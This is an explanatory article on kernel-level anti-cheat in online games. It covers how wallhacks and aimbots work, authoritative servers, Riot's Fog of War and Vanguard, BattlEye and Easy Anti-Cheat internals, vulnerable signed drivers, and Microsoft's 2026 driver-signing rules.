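# Kernel-level anti-cheat and the limits of protecting software on a machine its user controls

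## What a cheat needs from a computer its user owns

Kernel-level anti-cheat is software that the maker of an online game installs in the kernel of a player's operating system to stop that player from cheating. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, devices and every other program on the machine. Game companies first used ordinary programs that looked for known cheats. Since about 2000, their contest with cheat writers has moved to lower levels of the PC, first to the Windows kernel and then to start-up code, plug-in cards and security chips.

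Cheats are hard to eliminate partly because a player's computer must sometimes receive information that the player should not yet see. In Valorant, the team shooter that Riot Games launched in 2020, suppose one player stands still and aims at a corner while an opponent runs towards it from the far side. For a fraction of a second before the opponent steps out, the first player's screen shows only a wall, but their computer already holds the opponent's position in memory. Riot Games' *Peeking into VALORANT's Netcode* describes how a movement travels from one player's machine to the company's server, which processes it and sends the result to the other player's machine. Each step takes time, so if the server waited until the opponent was in plain view, the opponent would suddenly appear in the open. A cheat called a wallhack can read the position before the opponent steps out and draw the opponent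 through the wall.

Riot tried to shrink the interval. Paul Chamberlain, then the game's anti-cheat lead, built a system named Fog of War, in which the server withholds an opponent's position until the player is about to need it. In his first prototype, the server traced one straight line from the player's camera to the centre of each opponent and sent nothing if a wall blocked it. That failed because a shoulder clears a corner before the middle of the body does. Tracing ten lines per opponent worked better, but it took ten times the computation and still missed cases. He then had the server check whether the player could see an enlarged box around each opponent, stretched by the opponent's velocity multiplied by a look-ahead time longer than the expected network delay. For example, using round numbers that are not Riot's, a look-ahead of a tenth of a second adds half a metre to the box of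 an opponent running at five metres a second, and the server sends the position when that extra half metre comes into view.

The finished version keeps the look-ahead but replaces the lines with a precomputed table of which small cells of the map are visible from which others. If any part of the opponent's cell is visible from any part of the player's, the opponent is treated as visible. The check takes under 2% of the server's working time, down from half in the prototype.

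Both the look-ahead and the generous table deliberately reveal a little hidden information, because the game would feel broken otherwise. Chamberlain wrote that the system drastically reduces the time during which a wallhack has anything to read, though he gave no figure. *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, a June 2026 technical post by Phillip Koskinas from Riot's anti-cheat team, concedes that the fog in a fast shooter cannot hide everything. How much a cheat can read depends first of all on the game's design. In League of Legends, also from Riot, the player's machine holds little hidden information, and Koskinas reports that hardware for reading memory is of little use to cheaters there.

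### Secrets, state and input

A wallhack reads data that the game is meant to hide but changes none of it, so the server still receives commands that an honest player could have sent. Security engineers call this an attack on confidentiality. In *Anti-Cheat*, a study of cheats for 11 popular shooters, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) class wallhacks as a kind of "extra-sensory perception" (ESP), which also includes cheats that show things like opponents' health and weapons. ESP cheats get this data from the game's memory or from the rendering stages that turn it into a picture.

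Other cheats attack integrity by changing the game's data or code. According to Koskinas, nearly two decades ago a cheater could overwrite values in a running game and the server would send the result to everyone else. Game makers largely closed that route by making the server authoritative, meaning that it simulates the whole match itself and treats whatever a player's machine sends as a request. If a cheater now sets the ammunition counter to 999, only the number on their own screen changes. Tampering still helps cheaters where the server keeps no copy of its own, especially in the code that draws the picture and in the anti-cheat software.

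An aimbot has a third purpose, which is to supply input that no person produced. It moves the crosshair onto an opponent and often fires too. This is also an attack on integrity, in this case that of the input. An authoritative server is much less help against it, because each mouse movement is legal even though no person made it. Many aimbots now imitate natural aiming to make their input harder to distinguish from a person's.

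The aims combine. To aim at somebody, a cheat must know where that somebody is, and Collins, Muench and Chothia (2025), in *Watching the Watchers*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, list access to the game's memory as a requirement for aimbots and ESP alike. The usual aimbot therefore breaks secrecy first and then forges input. (A pixelbot, which finds its target in the picture on the screen, can skip the first step.)

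Strict servers have pushed cheaters towards forged input. In League of Legends, where the server decides everything that matters, most cheaters run scripts that cast spells and dodge with perfect timing. */dev*, a 2024 post under Koskinas's handle, mirageofpenguins, put the win rate of a well-run script at around 80% in ranked games. An authoritative server can reject an impossible move, but it cannot retract hidden information it has already sent to the player's computer or observe whether a person or a script is producing the input.

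### The layers of a PC

Whether a cheat can read memory or forge input undetected depends on which layer of the machine it runs in. Ordinary programs, such as games and browsers, run in the top layer, which Windows calls user mode. Each program has its own private view of memory and needs permission from Windows to read another's.

The kernel runs beneath ordinary programs, along with its drivers, which are pieces of code it loads, normally to run a device. Kernel code shares one memory space with few internal barriers, so a single faulty driver can crash the whole machine. Engineers number these levels as rings, with programs in ring 3 and the kernel in ring 0. The main restriction on access to ring 0 is that Windows, since the 64-bit edition of Vista, has by default refused to load drivers without a valid signature.

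A hypervisor may run lower still. It sits between an operating system and the hardware and controls how much memory and processor time the system gets, so it can read or alter a whole copy of Windows from outside. The firmware is below the hypervisor. It is the code on the motherboard that runs when the computer is turned on, sets up the hardware and starts the software that loads Windows.

Devices on the PCIe bus, the high-speed connection for graphics cards, network cards and similar hardware, sit outside this stack. They can use direct memory access (DMA) to read memory without going through the processor, so the read doesn't depend on any program or driver that might have detected it.

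Code that runs at a lower layer can falsify what code above it sees, and code that loads earlier can do the same to code that loads later. The contest between cheat and anti-cheat depends on this rule.

A cheat that runs deeper in the system than the anti-cheat program can control what that program sees. Riot Games' */dev/null*, the February 2020 post that announced the company's kernel driver, compares a user-mode program to a diner who has to ask the kitchen what went into the goulash. For example, an anti-cheat program might request a list from the kernel of everything that has opened the game's memory. If a cheat in the kernel has hooked the function that answers, diverting it through the cheat's own code, the cheat can delete its own entry and return a list that is well formed and plausible but incomplete. The program can't easily check the list another way, because the other ways also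 go through the kernel.

It also helps a cheat to load before the anti-cheat does. In December 2025 a member of Riot's anti-cheat team known as ItsGamerDoc explained that a PC is at its most privileged at power-on, and that whatever loads early can usually manipulate what loads after it. Windows and the game load near the end of this sequence. Koskinas gives the example of a flawed driver that runs before the game starts, places a cheat in the kernel and then unloads itself. An anti-cheat driver that loads ten minutes later may find nothing, even though it has the same ring 0 privileges as the cheat. Riot calls this the "Who Loads First?" problem. Writers of rootkits, malicious software that hides deep in a system, exploited the same principle. Dorner and Klausner (2024) note in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* that a rootkit that starts before the operating system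 has finished loading controls every driver and application that starts afterwards.

The rule describes what is possible, but deceiving anti-cheat software from below is hard because the deception must be complete. A hypervisor must pass for bare hardware, a memory-reading card must pass for a harmless device, and any slip is evidence. Koskinas says it is extremely difficult to run Windows inside Hyper-V, Microsoft's own hypervisor, without the anti-cheat software detecting it. Defenders can also use the rule by moving their own code lower and starting it sooner, but they are doing so on a machine that someone else controls.

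### The owner as the attacker

Antivirus software protects a customer who wants infections removed. Anti-cheat software protects a company and other players from the computer's user, who may be working against it. The course notes in Rutgers University's *Anti-Cheat Technology in Online Gaming* explain that an attacker has to trick a victim into running malware, while a cheater installs the cheat willingly and will bypass the system's protections to do it. Cheaters turn off one Windows security feature after another, and Riot's 2020 post observed that many would let a stranger's botnet take over their computer in exchange for an advantage in the game.

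Security engineers have rarely treated a computer's owner as a threat. Seth Schoen made this point in *Trusted Computing* (2003), where he criticised plans for PC hardware that would let a distant company verify which software a machine was running. He objected that the designers had done so deliberately, and he worried that a company that can check your software can also dictate it. Anti-cheat gives that worry some substance, because honest players have to install the driver too. Dorner and Klausner scored four widely used anti-cheat systems against seven typical properties of rootkits. Two of the systems, FACEIT Anti-Cheat and Riot's Vanguard, had at least four of the properties and so counted as rootkit-like.

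Researchers call this attacker, who owns the machine, the "man at the end". *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023), a paper on software protection, concludes that the defender cannot rely on any other service on the attacker's device. The defender can use only protections inside the software itself and remote servers. Defenders try to delay attacks and make them unprofitable, but don't expect to stop them all.

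In game cheating, the machine's owner is seldom the expert. A skilled developer finds the attack, and customers who could not have found it themselves run it at home. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues looked at 80 websites that sell cheats by subscription, at $10 to $240 a month, and estimated that between 30,000 and 174,000 people buy from them each month. The researchers therefore assume a weaker adversary than the textbook one. The customer runs an unmodified copy of Windows, because a modified one would be impractical to sell, and only the anti-cheat side has Microsoft's signature. They found cheats on sale for all 11 games they studied, even though the defender should in theory win under these assumptions.

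Their assumption also looks too favorable to defenders at the expensive end of the market. Koskinas mentions $300 kits that alter Windows as it loads and $6,000 hardware that reads memory. Given instructions, some customers will evidently become nearly as capable as the all-powerful attacker described in textbooks.

### The server and the ban

The defender has two advantages that a cheater can't remove by controlling the PC. The first is that the game is useless without the company's server. Someone who cracks a single-player game can play it offline for good, but a Valorant cheater has to connect to Riot every time they play.

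Besides simulating the match and withholding secrets, the server can refuse connections. When Riot extended Vanguard to League of Legends in 2024, machines without a valid Vanguard session could no longer connect. Automated accounts' time in games fell from over a million hours a day to under 5,000, according to the retrospective by mirageofpenguins. The server also keeps a record that the cheater cannot edit. *XGuardian* (2026), a paper on detecting cheats from match data, relies on the observation that an unfair advantage can only affect the game if it eventually shows up in actions the server receives. This helps less against wallhacks than against aimbots, because a restrained wallhacker looks like a player who guesses well. Chamberlain pointed out that opponents who anticipate your attack may simply have worked out that you attack the same spot every round.

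The company's second advantage is that it can ban cheaters. A cheat has to stay hidden in every match, because a single detection lets the company take away the account and whatever the player has earned or bought on it. The typical League of Legends cheater used to play more than 45 games before being banned, but played fewer than 10 after Vanguard arrived. Riot says most of the remaining delay is deliberate, so that cheat developers are slower to realise they have been caught.

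Companies use this power on a large scale. The publisher of the shooter PUBG banned 49,828 accounts in a single week of November 2026, 33,600 of them for cheating (Kicevski, 2026, *PUBG*). These totals count accounts, and one persistent person can lose several. A ban costs a player only the price of a replacement, and in 2024 a ready-made League of Legends account cost about $1.99.

Developers therefore use hardware bans, which bar the machine as well as the account by identifying the machine's parts, including the security chip known as the TPM. Apex Legends, another shooter, changed to a new kernel-level anti-cheat system on 29 September 2026. By late November its studio, Respawn, had issued 25,236 hardware bans, according to 2game.info's *Apex LegendsのBANが新アンチチートで51%増 処分の遅れも認める* (2026). Bans of all kinds were 51% above the old system's level. Respawn had also banned about 1,000 players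 by mistake and had to reverse the bans, and some hardware bans had hit the wrong devices. Blatant cheaters kept coming back on new accounts. The software detected them, but removing them took so long that some stayed in matches for up to four hours.

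## Server checks, scanners and the first kernel drivers, 2000 to 2019

### From trusted players to authoritative servers

In many early online games, each player's copy of the game calculated what had happened and sent the result to the other copies. If one copy reported that its player had hit somebody with a spell for 200 points of damage, the others subtracted 200 points without checking. *How to Hurt the Hackers* (Pritchard, 2000) called such copies "authoritative clients" (a client is the copy that runs on a player's machine). A cheater could edit the numbers in memory, the data files or the outgoing messages, and every other machine would accept the result. The problem was worst in games whose makers had added online play to a single-player engine by the quickest method. Pritchard worked at Ensemble Studios on Age of Empires, a strategy game in which cheating became so common that organisers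 cancelled tournaments.

For games without a central server, Pritchard recommended that every machine run the full simulation in step. A player's machine sends a request, such as an order to build a barracks, and every machine checks it against its own copy of the game before carrying it out. At intervals the machines also exchange checksums, short numbers computed from the whole state of the game, and drop any machine whose number differs. Pritchard also suggested skipping the request check on the machine that issued the order. The cheat then seems to work on the cheater's machine until the others drop it some time later, which leaves the cheater few clues about what went wrong.

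This stops a cheater from inventing gold, but it also puts the whole map on every machine. One hacker told Pritchard that he had found where Age of Empires kept each player's resources in memory. He could work out nearly every purchase his opponents made by reading those values a couple of hundred times a second. A sudden drop of 1,000 food and 800 gold meant an opponent was advancing to the Imperial Age. His program changed nothing, so no checksum could reveal it. Pritchard suggested scrambling the most telling values in memory, but admitted that this would only make them harder to find.

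Many shooters instead ran the simulation on one authoritative server. Bernier (2001), in *Server In-game Protocol Design and Optimization*, describes how Valve did this in Half-Life. Each command from a player's machine contains the length of time it covers, the direction the player is looking, the movement they want and the buttons they are holding. The server calculates the player's position, and the command has no field for it, so a cheater cannot cross the map by reporting a false position. Bernier considered letting each machine report its own position and hits, as some military simulators do, which would have saved a good deal of programming. He rejected the idea because it would have given people even more reason to hack the game.

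An authoritative server adds delay, which Valve hid by having the player's machine predict the server's results. At 50 frames a second and with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the machine is always about five commands ahead of the server's last reply. It runs those five commands itself, using the same movement code as the server, and draws the result. When the reply arrives, it overrides the prediction. A player who alters the movement code on their own machine may therefore fly for a moment on their own screen, but the server soon puts them back on the ground.

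Course slides from the University of Maryland noted in 2019 that some online games still gave players' machines authority for efficiency. Roblox's *Server authority model*, a guide for developers on its platform, explains that trusting a player's machine only for its inputs prevents flying and speed cheats.

Even a strict server has to accept the direction a player looks in, because that is an input. Cheaters exploited this early on with "aiming proxies" for the shooter Quake. The proxy ran on a second computer between the game and the server, tracked everyone's position from the network traffic, and inserted a command to turn towards an opponent just before each shot. According to Pritchard, the first versions could be detected because they fired out of players' backs. Server operators began to flag implausibly accurate aim, and the proxies' developers added enough randomness to stay below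 the threshold.

### What a fast shooter can hold back

An authoritative server can also withhold information from players' machines, which is impossible when every machine runs the full simulation. Riot's Fog of War withholds an opponent's position until just before the player's machine needs it, with an allowance for network delay. Smooth animation also requires the machine to receive positions before it displays them. Half-Life's server sent 20 updates a second by default, too few for fluid movement, so each player's machine drew opponents about 100 milliseconds in the past and moved them smoothly between positions it had already received. At Bernier's example speed of 500 units a second, an opponent's latest position in memory could be up to 50 units ahead of the one on screen.

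Withholding information about hidden opponents also causes problems elsewhere in the game, because the player's machine misses whatever those opponents do. Chamberlain recounts that in early versions of Valorant, a player could come round a corner and see an enemy standing when the enemy was actually crouched over the bomb, defusing it. Shots at the visible body then failed to register properly. Riot's engineers had to build a system that, when an opponent comes into view, restarts such actions and fast-forwards them to the right moment.

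Mistakes can also leak positions unnoticed. One character's jump ability played a sound that sometimes got stuck in an inaudible loop, so the server kept sending her position. Chamberlain found the bug only because he had built dashboards showing how long each character stayed revealed. He credits the system to starting work on it early, before other parts of the game had settled. A studio that wants to add such a system to a finished shooter would presumably have to revisit every ability and animation.

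### Scanners and the cheats beneath them

The company has to defend on the player's machine whatever its server can neither withhold nor check. Blizzard did this in World of Warcraft with a user-mode scanner called Warden. Greg Hoglund, a security researcher, reverse-engineered it in 2005, and Schneier published his description in *Blizzard Entertainment Uses Spyware to Verify EULA Compliance*. The scanner's code came fresh from Blizzard's servers and ran about every 15 seconds. It used Windows to list the loaded DLLs, which are files of code that programs load when needed. Hoglund called it spyware, though he thought it was only meant to check that players kept to their licence agreement.

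Warden relied on Windows for its information, so a cheat could evade it by corrupting what Windows reported. In November 2005, World of Warcraft cheaters gained a way to do this from copy-protection software that some Sony BMG music CDs installed. The software hid itself deep in the operating system and, as GameSpot's *Sony rootkit sparks legal onslaught* explained, could also hide any other file whose name contained a certain string of characters. Cheaters used it to conceal their programs without writing kernel code of their own, and Engadget's *Sony's DRM aids cheating in World of Warcraft* (2005) reported that Warden could not detect the hidden programs.

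Other cheat developers got into the kernel and intercepted a scanner's requests there. A scanner can sometimes detect clumsily falsified results. BattlEye, a German anti-cheat system, listed the visible windows on the desktop and reported any machine that seemed to have fewer than two, since so few suggested that somebody had tampered with the function that listed them. More careful falsifications got through. *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers*, by a member of secret club, a group of reverse engineers who had hacked games, reports that cheat developers exploited this weakness of user-mode scanners for years. Anti-cheat companies responded by putting their own drivers in the kernel.

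### The parts of a kernel anti-cheat

BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat are the best-known ready-made anti-cheat systems for game studios. BattlEye protects PUBG and Rainbow Six Siege, among others. Epic Games acquired Easy Anti-Cheat in 2018, uses it in Fortnite and offers it free to other developers.

Each has three main parts on the player's machine. A driver runs in the kernel, where it can watch the whole system and block some actions. A background service runs in user mode and passes information between the machine and the company's servers. A module loads inside the game's process (the running program and its private memory), where it can inspect the game directly. BattlEye calls these parts BEDaisy, BEService and BEClient, and they report to a fourth, BEServer, at the other end of the connection.

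Because of this division, only work that needs kernel privileges has to happen in the kernel, and much of the detection doesn't need them. In its analysis of BattlEye's scanning code, secret club (2019) found that most of the checks ran from the module inside the game. Like Warden, BattlEye sent scanning code from its server while people played, and it listed running programs through the same family of Windows functions that Warden had used 14 years earlier. The analysts recognised parts of the code from versions they had studied before, and suspected that BattlEye added new checks without ever removing old ones.

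Easy Anti-Cheat downloads an up-to-date driver and a game-specific module at each launch. According to Dorner and Klausner, the driver and the user-mode program then communicate through shared memory. To protect itself, Easy Anti-Cheat compares its driver in memory with a clean copy from the disk and deliberately crashes the game if the two differ. It won't start a game while BattlEye's driver is running.

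### One attempted read

Suppose a cheater playing a shooter under a system of this kind starts a second program, without special privileges, to read opponents' positions from the game's memory. On an unprotected PC this would usually work, because Windows normally lets a program read the memory of other ordinary programs that the same person is running.

Windows notifies the driver as soon as the new program starts, because the driver has registered a callback, a function of its own that Windows runs whenever a particular event occurs. Microsoft's *PsSetCreateProcessNotifyRoutineEx function (ntddk.h)* documents the callback for new processes. The driver therefore doesn't have to rely on a list of running programs requested later, which might be incomplete. A program's name or location alone can raise suspicion. In 2019 BattlEye checked running programs against short lists of both, and reported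 some that ran from folders such as Downloads or Temp. Running from such a folder is weak evidence of cheating, because many innocent programs do the same.

Next, the cheat needs a handle to the game. Windows issues a handle when one program asks to work with another. The request lists the actions the program wants to take, such as reading memory, writing to it or starting a thread (a sequence of instructions that a process runs), and the handle records which actions are allowed. Since the first service pack for Windows Vista, in 2008, a driver has been able to register a callback that inspects each request before Windows grants it. Microsoft's *ObRegisterCallbacks function (wdm.h)* specifies that Windows accepts this callback only from signed kernel code, so a user-mode scanner cannot use it.

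The driver can remove access rights from a program's request but cannot add any that the program did not ask for. If the cheat requests permission to look up basic information, read memory and write to it, the driver can remove the last two. Windows then issues a valid handle, but the cheat's first attempt to read the game's memory fails. Microsoft's *OB_PRE_CREATE_HANDLE_INFORMATION structure (wdm.h)* shows that the driver also receives the original request. The page lists writing but not reading among the rights that a driver may remove. However, Adrián Díaz, who has written a detailed walkthrough of kernel anti-cheat, reports that drivers can remove the read right too.

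The cheat might instead try to copy a more powerful handle that another program already holds. *Understanding Telemetry* (2023), a guide to kernel callbacks by the security company SpecterOps, explains that the same mechanism covers copying handles as well as opening them. The mechanism cannot act on a handle that a program obtained before the driver registered its callback. Easy Anti-Cheat therefore also lists all the open handles on the machine and flags any process with unauthorised access to the game.

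Instead of reading the game's memory from outside, a cheater can try to inject code into the game's process, where it could read that memory without a handle. If the code arrives as an ordinary DLL, Windows also alerts the driver to this. Microsoft's *PLOAD_IMAGE_NOTIFY_ROUTINE callback function (ntddk.h)* states that Windows sends this alert after it has placed the file in memory but before the file's code runs, which gives the driver a chance to examine it. Windows sends a separate notification when a new thread is created.

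Cheat developers avoid the file notification by copying code into memory themselves, a technique called manual mapping. Windows records whether the processor may run code from each region of a process's memory and whether the region came from a file. Normal program code is loaded from a file on disk, but manually mapped code usually sits in an executable region that belongs to no file, and both systems search for such regions. BattlEye scanned the game's entire address space and, with a few exceptions, reported the location, size and type of each one it found.

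It also compared memory with fragments of known cheats. The code that secret club analysed contained 28 such patterns, and the server could send more. Some were plain text that a cheat's author had left in the program, such as "PlayerESPColor" and "Aimbot". Others matched the format a cheat would use to display an opponent's health and distance. A new cheat that contained none of these patterns would pass this test, though the scanner might still detect that its code had not been loaded from a file.

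BattlEye scanned one other program in the same way, the overlay that Steam, the largest shop for PC games, uses to draw menus on top of whatever the player is running. Cheat developers had learned to hijack this overlay to draw on the game, and a scan of only the game's own memory would have missed these cheats.

### From a report to a ban

A suspicious region of memory still needs checking, because some legitimate software also generates code in memory as it runs. So the module sends a report and usually lets the match continue. BattlEye's report includes a number identifying the check that produced it and the details of what the check found. Easy Anti-Cheat reports more about code that has no corresponding file, sending its developers the text in that memory and the calls the code makes to Windows. If the code is a new cheat, this evidence may help them recognise it on other machines.

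Dorner and Klausner found that BattlEye responded to a report by sending more scanning code to the machine to collect more information. They considered BattlEye relatively lenient because it banned mainly people who deliberately evaded its protections. At most, it would remove someone using macros (recorded sequences of key presses) from the match or stop the game from starting. Easy Anti-Cheat's response to modified game files is similarly limited. It checks the files against a signed catalogue and blocks online play if they don't match, but still allows offline play.

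BattlEye also looked beyond the game. It sent its servers details of the processes running on the machine, especially those with open handles to the game, and checked for network connections to known cheat sellers. Many paid cheats contact the seller's server to confirm that the customer has a subscription, which helps prevent piracy. Some keep that connection open during play, when BattlEye could detect it.

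### Reads from inside the kernel

A determined cheater's remaining option is to load a driver. Windows reports this through the same callback that reports DLLs, with a process ID of zero to show that the new code belongs to the kernel. Microsoft evidently expected few drivers to use this callback. Microsoft's *PsSetLoadImageNotifyRoutine function (ntddk.h)* gives the original limit as eight drivers on a machine, and an update for Windows 8.1 raised it to 64 in April 2014.

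Easy Anti-Cheat logs drivers and any attempts to load them, and it blocks the drivers on a list. The list includes the driver for Cheat Engine, a popular tool for finding and editing values in a game's memory. It also includes drivers from Process Monitor and DebugView, two diagnostic programs that Microsoft distributes, because cheaters can use them to understand how a game works. BattlEye checks loaded drivers too. If it finds one with a known flaw that cheaters have used to get into the kernel, it closes the game and reports the player.

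A blocklist works only for drivers that somebody has already identified. Once an unknown driver is running, it can read the game's memory directly without asking Windows for a handle, so the callback that stripped the user-mode program of its rights never runs. The anti-cheat also gets no alert if the cheat's driver loaded first. Riot tried to solve this problem in 2020 by starting Vanguard's driver along with Windows.

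## Vulnerable signed drivers and anti-cheat that starts with Windows, from 2020

### What a signature proves

By default, Windows refuses to load drivers without a valid signature, so a cheat's driver must get past this check to load before the anti-cheat. A publisher makes a signature by running the driver's file and a private key through a mathematical function. Windows checks the signature against a certificate, which links the key to a named company. A valid signature shows that someone with the company's key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the code may still be malicious or badly written.

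In the early 2000s Microsoft began letting outside certificate authorities vouch for driver publishers, an arrangement called cross-signing. In the Microsoft announcement *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) admits that vetting varied and that the scheme gave no assurance that a driver was secure. Publishers also had to guard their own private keys, and thieves stole some. Microsoft ended cross-signing in 2021. Publishers now submit new drivers to the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program, where Microsoft checks their identity, scans the driver for malware and asks for compatibility test results. Microsoft then signs the driver with its own key.

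A cheat developer who wants a signature can buy or steal a certificate. The "extended validation" type costs about $600 a year, according to Koskinas, and the authority that issues it asks for a business address and articles of incorporation. Cheat developers don't want those on public record, so they usually steal somebody's identity. Every copy of the cheat carries the same certificate, so once an anti-cheat company has identified one copy, it can ban everyone else who runs the cheat. The developer then needs a new identity and another $600.

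Microsoft's checks have failed too. *Investigating and Mitigating Malicious Drivers*, which Microsoft published in June 2021, describes someone who submitted malicious drivers to the certification scheme and distributed them to gamers in China. The drivers let players disguise their location and play from anywhere, and could help them take over other players' accounts. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had stolen its signing key. It added that an attacker would first need administrator rights on the machine or have to persuade the user to install the driver, but a cheater would install it willingly.

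### Flaws in legitimate drivers

Instead of getting a driver signed, a cheat developer can use one that already has a signature. Hardware makers write drivers that let ordinary programs change settings such as a fan's speed or a keyboard's lighting. The program sends a request, and the driver carries it out with the kernel's privileges. If the driver does not restrict what programs may request, a cheat can use it to read or write any part of memory. Windows loads the driver because the signature is genuine.

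Security researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable driver" because the attacker supplies the flawed driver instead of having to find one on the machine. The cheat's installer loads the driver and uses the flaw to write to kernel memory. It can then change the setting that makes Windows require signatures and load an unsigned driver, or copy the cheat directly into the kernel. Malware uses the same method, and in December 2021 Microsoft named five malware families that had exploited such flaws, one of which dated from 2008. Some attackers used their kernel access to disable antivirus software before running ransomware or spyware.

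At the same time, Microsoft opened a reporting centre where anyone can submit a suspect driver for automatic analysis. The analysis looks for drivers that let ordinary programs read or write arbitrary memory, operate hardware ports directly, or reach storage without going through Windows's access controls. Any driver that gives a program free access to physical memory is enough for a wallhack, since that memory includes the game's data.

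Koskinas says that cheaters have hundreds of these drivers to choose from. When someone discovers a flaw, the manufacturer can often revoke the old certificate and publish a corrected driver. But if the manufacturer has gone out of business, nobody is left to sign a correction. Koskinas gives the example of a backlit keyboard from a defunct company. If the driver's certificate were revoked, the owner would have to give up the keyboard. Microsoft can't block many of the flawed drivers without disabling hardware that a lot of people still use.

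### Vanguard's unbroken run

Flawed drivers make the "Who Loads First?" problem so hard because the driver may be gone before the anti-cheat starts. The anti-cheat then has to search for a cheat whose form it doesn't know. The member of secret club who defended kernel anti-cheat in April 2020 compared this to checking whether anybody has tampered with a parcel in the post. The recipient often doesn't know exactly what should be inside, and can only look for things that definitely shouldn't be. Watching the parcel from the moment somebody packs it is more reliable.

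Riot built Vanguard on that principle. Like BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat, it combines a kernel driver with user-mode software and a server, but its driver starts with Windows. Hymes, Hillick and colleagues (2020), from Riot's security, privacy and anti-cheat teams, explain that the user-mode software, called the client, handles detection while a game is running. If the client doesn't recognise the driver, it treats the machine as untrusted, and the player can't play Valorant.

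Until a game starts, the main task of Vanguard's driver is to watch for vulnerable drivers. It keeps a local blocklist of the ones cheaters use most, so it needs no connection to Riot. If a listed driver appears, Vanguard unloads. Suppose a cheat's installer loads a listed driver five minutes after the PC starts. The driver places the cheat and is gone within seconds. When the player launches Valorant five minutes later, a search of the kernel might find nothing. But Vanguard is no longer running, so the player can't play until they restart the PC. If Vanguard is still running when the game launches, Riot concludes that no listed driver has loaded since Vanguard started.

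A player with an innocent reason to use a listed driver can turn Vanguard off, but Dorner and Klausner confirm that the game won't start again until the player restarts the PC.

Riot's blocklist, like any other, misses flawed drivers that the company doesn't know about. Vanguard also can't verify anything that happened before it started, such as an attack by a bootkit, which alters Windows as it loads.

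Even so, watching the ways into the kernel is easier than looking for every cheat. Koskinas reports that coding agents have made cheats so easy to write that Riot now finds more of them than ever, many with only one user. Scanning for fragments of known cheats is little use against those, but they still need a way into the kernel, and there are fewer flawed drivers than cheats. Still, Koskinas estimates that policing vulnerable drivers makes up nearly a third of what Vanguard does, partly because Riot tries not to disrupt players who use them innocently.

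He also describes the early start as unique to Vanguard, but Dorner and Klausner found it in FACEIT Anti-Cheat too. FACEIT runs its own ranked matches for Counter-Strike and other games, with stricter anti-cheat than the games' own.

### Microsoft's blocklist

Microsoft introduced its own blocklist of vulnerable drivers as an option in version 1809 of Windows 10. At first the list applied only to PCs that used HVCI, a feature that checks kernel code before it runs, or that ran S mode, a restricted edition of Windows (Microsoft, 2022). It has been enabled by default on all PCs since version 22H2 of Windows 11.

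The list was out of date for a long time. Microsoft said in a December 2021 post that Windows Update regularly delivered new versions of the list to PCs that used it. The Stack's *windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for three years* reported that this had not happened, and that Microsoft had since rewritten its guide to say that the list changes with each major release of Windows. In October 2022 Microsoft fixed the fault that had kept new entries from reaching older versions of Windows. Neowin's *This Windows security feature blocks dangerous drivers before they strike* says the list is normally updated once or twice a year, which gives a cheat developer months to use a newly discovered flaw.

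Mondoo's *CVE 2022 50238*, an entry in a database of security flaws, records that the copy of the blocklist on a typical PC also omits some drivers from the list Microsoft publishes online. Microsoft says it gives general users a smaller list to avoid compatibility problems, while organisations can apply the full one if they accept the risk. Blocking a driver can stop a device from working and occasionally crashes Windows. Neowin adds that the blocklist allows any driver it doesn't name, although Microsoft itself recommends listing the drivers a machine may load and blocking the rest.

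Microsoft's driver blocklist doesn't stop a determined cheater, because a PC's owner can turn it off in the Windows Security app and restart. Microsoft has to allow this for customers whose devices would otherwise stop working. Riot can probably be stricter, because when Vanguard shuts itself down over a driver, the device keeps working and the player loses only access to the game.

### The 2026 signing rules

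Although Microsoft ended cross-signing in 2021 and the certificates have all expired, Windows continued to load many of the old drivers. Waxman announced in March 2026 that this would stop, starting with the April update for recent versions of Windows 11. By default, Windows would load only drivers that had passed Microsoft's certification and reputable older ones on an allow list. Microsoft compiled that list from two years of data on billions of driver loads.

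Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* describes a trial period before the change takes effect on a PC, during which Windows records the drivers it would have blocked but still loads them. Enforcement begins after 100 hours of use and three restarts without any such driver. If one loads, both counts return to zero. A PC used with an old scanner every week or so may therefore never leave the trial period, so the scanner would keep working. A cheater could presumably put off enforcement forever in the same way, by loading an old cross-signed driver at least once every 100 hours.

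The owner can also remove the policy. They turn off Secure Boot, the firmware feature that allows only accepted boot software to start, then delete the policy's files and restart. They can then turn Secure Boot back on. Microsoft made the process manual so that malware with administrator rights could not remove the policy, but a person at the keyboard can do it in a few minutes by following the instructions on Microsoft's support page.

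Certification doesn't guarantee that a driver is free of flaws, so cheaters can still exploit certified drivers that nobody has blocked. They can also choose an older version of Windows. Koskinas compared the share of players Riot caught cheating on each version over 90 days and found that cheaters favour the older ones. He concludes that they downgrade to take advantage of missing security features and known flaws.

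The change may cause more trouble for honest owners of old hardware. In *Advancing Windows driver security + The Windows Driver Policy*, a discussion on a forum for driver developers, one participant calls it a nightmare for devices that work perfectly well and whose drivers nobody has reason to update. The participant also expects it to push more small companies out of the Windows market. Once enforcement begins, an ordinary user can't exempt a single driver and must either get a certified version from the publisher or turn off the whole policy.

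### The lighting driver of August 2026

A dispute over one old driver disrupted several games in the summer of 2026. After a Windows 11 update on 11 August, ARC Raiders, The Finals and Marvel Tokon: Fighting Souls began to freeze or close on some PCs, and sometimes the whole PC restarted. On 20 August, Hunt (2026) reported in *ARC Raiders developer Embark Studios confirms Windows 11's KB5121003 update* that Embark, which makes the first two games, had confirmed the crashes and offered a temporary fix.

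Microsoft traced the problem to a driver called inpoutx64. Harper (2026), in *Microsoft Admits Latest Windows 11 Update May Break Your Games*, explains that it lets ordinary programs communicate directly with hardware. It was originally used for old equipment such as parallel ports, but programs that monitor hardware or control coloured lights now rely on it. Many of the people affected may not have known they had it. The driver can stay on a PC long after the owner has removed the lighting software, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Une mise à jour de Windows 11 fait planter des jeux* (2026).

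Drivers that open hardware ports to ordinary programs are among those Microsoft's reporting centre looks for, so anti-cheat software has good reason to distrust them. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) blames the crashes on anti-cheat systems that react harshly to such drivers. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft blames RGB peripherals for crashing Windows 11* also says this is likely, but notes that Microsoft had not explained the underlying cause. Harper points out that all the affected games used Unreal Engine 5, which is another possible explanation. Although the conflict with the driver is well established, anti-cheat's role in it remains uncertain.

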